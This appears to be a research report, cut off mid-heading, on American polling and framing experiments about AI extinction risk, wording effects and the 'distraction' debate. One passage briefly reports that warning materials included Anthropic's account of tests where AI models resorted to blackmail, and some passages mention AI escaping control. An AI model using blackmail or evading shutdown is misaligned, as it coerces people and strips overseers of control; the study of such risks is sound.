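YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the clearest sign of a political divide. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users, who ridiculed such fears, are therefore a poor guide to liberal opinion.

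YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found an even larger gap between the parties. In a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Other polls show almost no partisan difference. In July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. Clearer Thinking found no link between political views and concern about AI overall or superintelligence in particular. Two thirds of nablatheta's respondents didn't associate preventing existential risk with either party, and the rest were evenly split between the two.

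The difference is partly due to how the pollsters counted. When about 85% of people say that AI is at least somewhat risky, the parties can't differ much. Asking who finds the risk "very serious" measures strength of feeling, and can reveal a gap that the broader question can miss. Liberals and conservatives also tend to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans, because both parties include many moderates.

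Timing may also matter, because the polls with the smallest partisan gaps all came before Donald Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax on 14 September 2026, and the *Economist* poll came a few days after. But a modest gap existed before his remark. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

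Both parties' voters still lean the same way, however. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and equal shares of the two groups were "almost certain". Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. The subject seems to be becoming partisan in how strongly people feel, but Republican voters still seem much more worried than their president.

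### Did viral posts change opinion?

The Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac polls came out within about three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which appeared on 8 September 2026. In March, 41% of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI *could potentially* threaten human survival. The second statement is much easier to agree with, so the 32-point gap can't be treated as a change of opinion.

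A majority may also have held similar views a year earlier. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. The article is less definite than its headline and says only that AI will "maybe" do so. Still, the survey's date makes it harder to credit Coxon with creating the majority in Politico's poll.

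The best comparison uses a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the thread, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March 2026. Most of the rise therefore came before Coxon posted. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that March, had already reported that views of AI were souring.

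This is decent evidence that the thread didn't transform general attitudes to AI. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, since someone might become much more afraid of superintelligence in 2030 without changing their mind about today's chatbots. Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure to compare with its survival question. YouGov did ask liberals and conservatives the same question about extinction twice, but three years apart, so the increase among liberals could have begun long before September.

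Even if a poll had asked the same question in late August and again in mid-September, any change in the answers could have had several causes. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump replied to the critics two days later, and television covered the whole argument. Asking people whether they had seen Coxon's thread wouldn't isolate its effect either, because people already worried about AI were probably more likely to see it.

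## How much do poll answers depend on the wording?

Wording can change the size of a majority by 20 points or more, and changing the alternative offered can turn a majority for banning more powerful AI into a small minority. Estimates of the chance of extinction are even less stable. In one case, the typical answer became 750,000 times smaller when researchers asked people to express it differently. But support for regulating AI has outweighed opposition under almost every wording pollsters have tried. Many people seem to want caution in general without having settled views on particular policies or probabilities.

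The best evidence comes from split-sample experiments, in which pollsters randomly give respondents different wordings of the same question. Comparing separate polls is less reliable. In January 2023, 55% of Americans told Monmouth University that they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% were opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked almost the same question and estimated 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Support differed by 15 points even though the wording hardly changed, so a gap of that size between two pollsters doesn't show that wording caused it.

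### The term

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for a report the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2019. They randomly assigned each person one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten products used that technology. The list included Google Search, Netflix recommendations, driverless cars and industrial robots.

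The term affected the answers for every product except social robots, or nine of the ten. Running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, so Zhang and Dafoe set a threshold ten times stricter than usual, and all nine results passed it easily. Compared with people who saw "AI", those who saw "automation" ticked about one more product, and those who saw "robotics" ticked about half a product fewer. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT.

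Changing the term didn't necessarily change what people wanted done. In a separate experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Overall, 82% agreed, with no clear difference between the terms. The statement is so mild that people could agree with it whichever machine they had in mind.

The same people did show less support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" than for developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Zhang and Dafoe defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, so people may have been reacting to the machines described rather than to the term.

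These experiments did not test the word "superintelligence". Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey comes closer. It found people slightly more cautious about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI, but it also gave each term its own description. To isolate the effect of the word, a pollster could give everyone the same description and randomly label the machine "superintelligence", "AGI" or "advanced AI". Leaving out the description would instead test what people imagine when they see each word.

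The way a poll describes AI can greatly affect the answers. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of its respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%, and suggested that Monmouth's phrase had made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, and only 19% of its respondents said the two would balance, against 46% in Monmouth's poll. People who expected slightly more good than harm may have chosen "equal" in Monmouth's poll because it was the closest answer.

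### The answer scale

The biggest known effect of an answer scale on this subject comes from research introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to express the risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

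| Risk by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The last column is one X divided by the other, so 15 million divided by 20 gives 750,000. The median is the middle answer, so a few extreme answers can't explain the gap.

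Before filling in the X, people saw ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president. Taken literally, the median answer means that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a random newborn is to become US president. It seems unlikely that many people believed this before the survey, or that many believed the chance of extinction was 5%.

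The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are in view. Percentages bring to mind whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without considering 0.0001%. The lightning and president examples push answers toward lower probabilities. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. A reader of the announcement proposed a better test, which would show some people the rare events as percentages and others a list of common events as "1 in X".

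The answer format may matter less for experts and superforecasters. In the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If "1 in X" made the experts' estimate only a hundred times smaller, 3% would become about 1 in 3,300. The same caution applies to the p(doom) estimates people post online, which are nearly always percentages.

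Verbal scales avoid false precision, but the answers still depend on the time frame and the type of question. In 2023, 44% of respondents told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but the question set no time limit. That April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, because a person can think AI is somewhat likely to end humanity eventually, unlikely to do so soon, and less likely to do so than nuclear war.

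Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, in the same month that 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. People can therefore report concern about extinction in a poll without worrying about it much from day to day.

### The alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, taken on 10 and 11 June. The institute recruited them from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and weighted the results to resemble the electorate. The reported margin of error of 4.2 percentage points accounts for chance variation but not for any effect of the wording.

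Three of the questions were forced choices between two policies, with a "not sure" option. "No regulation" left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. "Mandatory standards" required companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models. The ban made it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved it safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
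|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that voters back a ban by almost four to one, and an opponent could truthfully report that they reject it by three to one. (This is yet another 63%, unrelated to the earlier ones.)

A voter who ranks mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last will choose the ban in the first question and standards in the second, without changing their mind. The institute seems to have asked the same people both questions. If so, the ban's fall from 63% to 21% means that at least 42% of all respondents chose it the first time and not the second. At most 13% of respondents could have moved to "not sure", so at least 29% must have switched to standards. These numbers fit the institute's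 view that support for the ban is mainly a rejection of having no rules.

When a poll asks only whether people support a ban, they have to imagine the alternative themselves. They may say yes if they assume the alternative is doing nothing, or no if they assume Congress will otherwise pass sensible safety rules. Readers can't tell from a single yes-or-no figure which assumption people made.

The descriptions of the options also favoured standards. In the full questions, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), only the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and AI that escapes human control. The no-regulation option included no argument in its favour, such as faster medical research. Standards would probably have won anyway, given margins of 70 and 45 points, but perhaps by less. The ban was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it would cover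 any system more powerful than those available in June 2026, including a slightly better chatbot.

The institute also tested how support for a ban on new data centres changed with the alternative. Voters preferred banning them in their community to allowing them with no rules for AI, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with safeguards, including help for displaced workers, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the safeguards. This 19-point drop was smaller than the 42-point drop for the ban on more powerful AI, so opposition to local data centres seems to depend less on the alternative than support for halting AI does. This may be because voters have firmer views about a building they can picture.

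### Agree-or-disagree statements

In the same survey, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them". This is one of the largest majorities for holding back something like superintelligence, but the format probably helped produce it.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing is polite and takes little effort, especially when the statement sounds reasonable and mentions no downside. A pollster can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement, here that companies should be free to build such AI before they can show that they can control it. Without acquiescence, about 8% should agree, the same share that rejected the original statement. If 18% agreed, roughly 10% would probably agree with either version,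 and real support for the original would be closer to 72% than 82%. The institute did not publish a reversed version.

Another of its statements says both that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, so the 84% who agreed may not all believe the risk is serious.

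People can easily agree with statements on both sides of a question. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 69.5% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These figures total 121.2%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both can be reasonable, because a technology can surprise us in good and bad ways. Only 39.7% agreed that AI would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't, so a tendency to agree with any statement is unlikely to explain most of an 82% majority.

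The 82% is also compatible with the 21% who chose a ban over standards. The first question was about what companies should do about AI smarter than humans, while the second was about a legal ban on anything stronger than current systems. A voter could want companies to hold back from superintelligence and still prefer safety rules to a ban on the next model.

Agree-or-disagree questions are more useful for tracking changes over time. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows the share of Ipsos respondents who agreed with statements about AI each year from 2022 to 2025. If about the same share of people agree out of habit every year, each figure is somewhat too high, but the change between years is still informative.

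### When the wording made little difference

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans one of three randomly assigned questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no background, 61% when it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and 60% when it also included an argument against one. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect.

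Rethink Priorities repeated the question that month with what it considered a more neutral description, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. It estimated that 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. The description may explain the lower support, but YouGov's own version with an argument against the pause had drawn no less support than its other versions. The different sample and the neutral option could also explain the drop. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

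The YouGov experiment added information but kept the policy and the choice the same. The AI Policy Institute made a much bigger change by giving people different alternatives to choose between. To find out whether support for a ban on superintelligence is firm, a pollster should therefore vary the alternatives as well as the introduction.

### Firm opinions and answers made up on the spot

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an influential theory of how people answer surveys. According to this theory, people often have no ready-made opinion, so they roughly average whatever considerations come to mind, from their own experience or from the question itself. For example, a nurse who has never thought about AI law might favour light regulation after a question about faster diagnosis, and strict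 regulation after one about bioweapons.

Some people claim knowledge they can't have. When Ipsos asked about a politician it had invented, 12% said they knew at least a fair amount about the person. Dreksler and colleagues also cite a Pew finding that 4% to 7% of people in online opt-in polls give bogus answers, which tend to be positive. Both the 8% who chose no regulation over standards and the 82% who agreed about smarter-than-human AI may therefore include some people who weren't paying attention. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to the answers of people who failed its attention checks, which helps, but the checks can't catch everyone.

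A "don't know" option makes it easier for people to admit they have no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues used a database of questions from studies between 2014 and 2023, and only 11% of those questions offered one. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results. The four published answers, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so people who were unsure appear to have had no way to say so. On another question in that survey, about who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 35% chose neither.

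But stable results don't prove that opinions are firm. Many of the people who supported a pause in 2023 had probably never considered one. Those who were generally wary of AI could have made up a cautious answer to each of YouGov's three versions. Such answers are useful evidence of that wariness, but they don't show that people would still support a pause after a month of argument about it. To find out, a pollster would need to ask the same people again later, and ask whether the issue would affect their vote.

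The numbers in the "1 in X" survey look much more made up. Hardly anyone can have held a considered view that fits both 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million. People may still have had a real opinion, such as "possible but very unlikely", and expressed it as a different number in each format.

### Which results are robust?

Dreksler and colleagues found that people generally supported many kinds of AI regulation. When a proposal lacked majority support, supporters still usually outnumbered opponents, and many people were undecided. The level of support varied more. In a 2021 US survey, far fewer people supported government regulation of AI than supported its "careful management", a phrase that doesn't commit respondents to any particular policy. Dreksler and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about how people rank the risks of AI.

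More recent polls fit this pattern. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, a majority each time. The proposals also varied, so the 19-point range isn't due to wording alone. The institute says that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. This is reassuring about the panel, but it didn't test the effect of wording because YouGov used identical questions.

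Dreksler and colleagues also complain that surveys rarely tell people about a policy's downsides, though some do. In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but still favoured all five of the domestic AI rules it asked about. The lowest of the AI Policy Institute's eight results, 59%, came from a question about government safety tests that mentioned the risk of slower American AI development and too much government influence. But the institute didn't say how long the delay would be. Its respondents might accept a month's wait for a new medical model but refuse to wait five years, and these polls don't show how long a delay they would accept.

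## Do warnings and promises change what people believe?

Reading a few pages about the dangers of AI makes people more negative about it, at least for the next few minutes. Promises can make people more positive, but in the one experiment that compared full articles of each kind, the promises had at most half as much effect. The average shift is usually about a tenth of the answer scale or less. Very few experiments have dealt with superintelligence itself, and nobody seems to have checked whether a warning about it still affects people a month later.

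### A sentence and an article

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested two emphasis frames on 1,936 US adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT. One group read a "social progress" sentence, which said AI makes people safer and solves many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered three questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

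Support averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.50 after neither, 2.41 after Pandora's box and 2.55 after both. Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was too large to put down to chance. That gap was 0.17 times the typical spread of people's answers. A random person from the progress group would be more supportive than a random person from the Pandora's box group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

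The participants also saw either no pictures or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to reinforce a sentence with the same mood. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Pandora's box with the film villains. These are the two extremes of 16 combinations, so the gap probably overstates the effect of a well-chosen picture.

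In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University tested mock news articles of about 400 words, much longer than a single-sentence warning. They gave 829 Americans an article on AI's benefits and 877 an article on its risks, while 1,330 others read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how much each article shifted the average answer on seven-point scales, compared with the group that read only the definition.

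| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article on risks also reduced people's trust that science solves more problems than it creates, by 0.22 points.

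Warnings may have had more effect because people give more weight to bad news, or because they had already heard the promises. The article on risks may also simply have been more persuasive. The researchers used only one article of each kind, so they can't separate these explanations.

The study mentions uncontrolled superintelligent machines as one of AI's risks, but its two articles covered the same subjects, most of them everyday ones. On education, for example, one article described the promise of personal tuition and the other the risk that students might never learn to write. None of the questions were about extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the results don't cover people who scroll past a warning.

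### Human-like language and warnings of catastrophe

Critics often object to saying that AI "thinks" or "wants" something because they expect such language to mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without a computer science background through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test.

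718 participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text came in two versions. One stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 read warnings: excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

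The human-like wording made little or no difference. An ordinary significance test can't support that conclusion, because a study that is too small can miss a real effect. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the results under one hypothesis by their probability under another.

A fair coin lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses about 8% of the time. If the coin could instead have any bias from 0% to 100% heads, with every bias equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 101, or about 1%. The result is about eight times as probable if the coin is fair, which is a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of "no bias". Five heads in ten tosses would give a factor of only 2.7, because ten tosses are too few to distinguish clearly between the two possibilities.

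Hou and colleagues treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the two kinds of AI system, the factor in favour of "no effect" was above 3 on 12 of their 13 measures. The factor was 7.1 on whether humans might lose control of AI.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed that real effects are typically about an eighth of the answer scale. When they halved the assumed size, the number of measures favouring "no effect" fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No measure changed to clearly supporting an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one session of exposure to human-like language has no moderate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one.

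The warnings had clearer effects. On scales four points wide, readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for a change rather than its size, were about 147,000 and 37. Hou and colleagues call the overall effect substantial, but the larger shift, 0.40 points, is less than the half-point they treat as "a small but meaningful effect". The warnings seem to have had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

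On the question closest to superintelligence, whether humans could lose control of AI, readers' average agreement fell from 3.21 to 3.07 after the warnings, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.68. This result is hard to interpret because readers rated different statements before and after. The earlier statements were mild, such as that humans may rely too much on AI, while the later ones were stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. A reader could easily have become more worried and still agreed less with the stronger statements.

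Comparing them with the people who read neutral explanations helps to correct for this, because both groups answered the same two sets of statements. The neutral group's average started at almost the same level, about 3.19, and fell much further, to about 2.64. The people who read warnings therefore ended up about 0.43 points more worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues tested only the before-and-after change, so this comparison is rough. It suggests that the warnings did increase fear of losing control, by about as much as they changed the other two opinions.

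### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked directly about the chance of disaster. Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard, where he hosted an event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, so he was helping to study the effect of his own talk.

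About 180 people came. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human writing. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

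Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median jumped when enough of them moved up to the next one. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

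| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The trend across the other groups is stronger evidence, and it is plausible, since newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments before. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would create some of the same pattern.

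The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a prediction of human extinction in its title. They began at around 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey. The Harvard figures therefore cannot be used to estimate public opinion. The size of the change may also differ among the general public, because people who attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, or may already have accepted so much of it that their views could change only a little.

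There was also no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without attending. Kestin and Soares can still show that the same people gave different answers about an hour apart, and outside news is unlikely to have caused that. But they can't tell whether people responded to the arguments, a confident speaker, a room full of people who agreed, or a sense of which answer the organisers wanted. Anonymous voting reduces that last problem but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive the event was.

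The organisers could have fixed much of this by assigning seats by lottery and giving both surveys to the people who missed out. The comparison would still have measured the effect of the whole evening rather than the arguments alone.

### Explaining AI instead of warning about it

Other researchers have tried to change opinions by explaining how AI works and who is responsible for it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults in total. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023. Participants either read one short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message, and then rated statements about AI.

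The messages were mostly about bias and regulation, and none was about superintelligence. The most relevant ones described the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. Two versions reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2%. A message like this might make superintelligence seem less plausible, although the surveys didn't ask about that.

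When a message compared AI to an echo of society's biases, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by only 1.75%. It rose by 6.5% when the message added that powerful people control the technology. This suggests that a metaphor may affect beliefs less than the claim attached to it, much as human-like wording had less effect than catastrophic content in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

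The biggest of these effects are probably exaggerated, because the FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages on several outcomes each and its published graphs show only the results that support its recommendations. At the usual threshold, which the institute used, about one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance. If there were five outcomes, for example, about eight of the 160 comparisons would be false positives. The claim that AI produces meaningful results only "through human design and interpretation" is harder to defend now than it was in 2023.

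The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. This may be good advice, but the institute never compared its messages with a warning about extinction, so its experiments can't show which would work better.

### When people hear both sides

In most of these experiments, people read one message and answered questions immediately, without hearing from the other side. Bingaman and colleagues did include a group that read both sentences. Its average support was 2.55, between the averages of the two groups that read only one. This would fit the messages cancelling out, but the difference from either group was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that they did.

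AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 people on arguments for existential risk. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who read the arguments together with counterarguments lowered their risk estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, increases were slightly more common than decreases, and estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. These figures are best treated as provisional because PulseAugur's account is a short summary written by an AI model.

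At Harvard, by contrast, estimates rose even though Kestin had raised objections. Soares could answer each one immediately, and the audience had come to hear him. A rebuttal printed below an argument comes last and goes unanswered. The order of the messages and who can reply may therefore matter as much as whether people hear both sides.

### How long do the effects last?

An article may change people's answers only because it is fresh in their minds, and the effect might then fade as soon as they think about something else. The effect might last if the article gave them a reason they hadn't known and still accept. A survey taken right after they read the article can't show which of these will happen.

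No study of warnings about superintelligence seems to have included a delayed follow-up, so the closest evidence comes from other subjects. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports conversations in which a chatbot argued for free trade or a legal market in kidneys, using moral principles, practical consequences, emotional appeals or stories. All four kinds of argument changed opinions at first, and most of the changes remained after a week, but only the stories still had an effect at seven weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly tended to change their opinions more, but people who remembered the argument accurately did not.

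This suggests that a memorable story about an AI system escaping control might outlast a careful argument about why one could escape. The thesis shows that effects of this kind can last for weeks, but it doesn't show that the effects of warnings about superintelligence last as long. A conversation demands more thought than a post, and few people have heard much about kidney markets from their friends.

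### From experiments to feeds

A few researchers have tested real media. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news videos or articles about AI, with 50 people for each. Depending on the item, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern about existential risk from AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Roughly 30% to 52% of people also gave AI a more prominent place when they listed possible causes of extinction.

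That last result may partly reflect memory, because people who have just watched a video about dangerous AI will naturally think of AI when asked what might end humanity. There was again no control group. Items from outlets that viewers trusted tended to have more effect, but the items also differed in content. One of the least effective, a Fox News video, was about how the White House had responded to concerns.

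In *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues came closer to reproducing a social media feed by showing people tweets about AI image generators. One group saw competing interpretations. The study was about art, but researchers could easily use the same design for posts about superintelligence.

Even with real posts, a survey differs from a feed in ways that could make warnings either weaker or stronger:

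- People in experiments are paid to read, whereas people on a feed can move on after a second. When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to choose among competing messages about AI, existential risk scored lowest, so many users may scroll past it.
- A feed can repeat a message for months. Suppose a warning adds six percentage points to someone's estimate of the risk, and half of any increase fades each week. After four weeks, one warning would leave less than half a point. But if the person saw a new one every week, and each added another six points, the increase would level off at between six and twelve points. These numbers are invented, and later warnings would probably add less than the first.
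- Warnings arrive with replies and scornful comments. Someone on Bluesky might come across Soares's argument only in a post that ridicules it.
- If a recommendation system mostly shows warnings to people who already fear superintelligence, those people may become more certain while nobody else changes their mind. The Harvard results suggest that such an audience would also move less than newcomers.

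Nobody seems to have measured how these forces balance for posts about superintelligence. Researchers could do so with volunteers who let a browser extension change their feeds. For a month, the extension would add warnings to some people's feeds, warnings with rebuttals to others', and unrelated posts to the rest. The researchers would ask everyone the same questions before the month, at its end and three months later, without saying which posts they were studying.

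## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms, or move people to act?

Reading about human extinction doesn't seem to make people less worried about the harms AI already causes. There is also little sign so far that extinction warnings draw journalists, legislators and funders away from AI's other problems, though this is harder to judge. The warnings have led tens of thousands of people to write to lawmakers or sign petitions, a tiny fraction of those who tell pollsters they are concerned. Opponents of local data centres have had more visible success.

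### The case for distraction

Legislatures, newspapers and foundations have limited time, space and money, so extinction warnings can divert attention from present harms. For example, if a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing on AI asking a chief executive about superintelligence, it can't use that hearing to ask why a hiring program rejects qualified women. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a dramatic subject can crowd out duller ones even if everyone involved is sincere.

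Many critics argued in 2023 that extinction warnings distract from present harms. A *Nature* editorial that June urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

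The House of Lords later said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also presents a version of this argument for poorer countries, in which wealthy people's fear of extinction draws investment to the digital economy while they ignore people suffering now.

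Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, because rules for future machines cost them little today. But at least one large company preferred to talk about the present. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation crowd out "proximate challenges".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Critics who point to effects such as hype, heavier investment in AI and the prominence of technology executives need to show that extinction warnings caused each effect and that each one draws attention away from present harms. Investment may have risen because ChatGPT impressed people, which would also explain why more of them began to worry about extinction. A company could still distract regulators by talking only about future systems and playing down the harm done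 by current ones.

To call extinction warnings a "distraction" is also to assume that the risk doesn't deserve the attention. A fire alarm distracts people from their work, and whether that is bad depends on whether there is a fire. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% will want legislators to spend a lot of time on it, and no study of attention can prove them wrong.

### What happens to individual opinions

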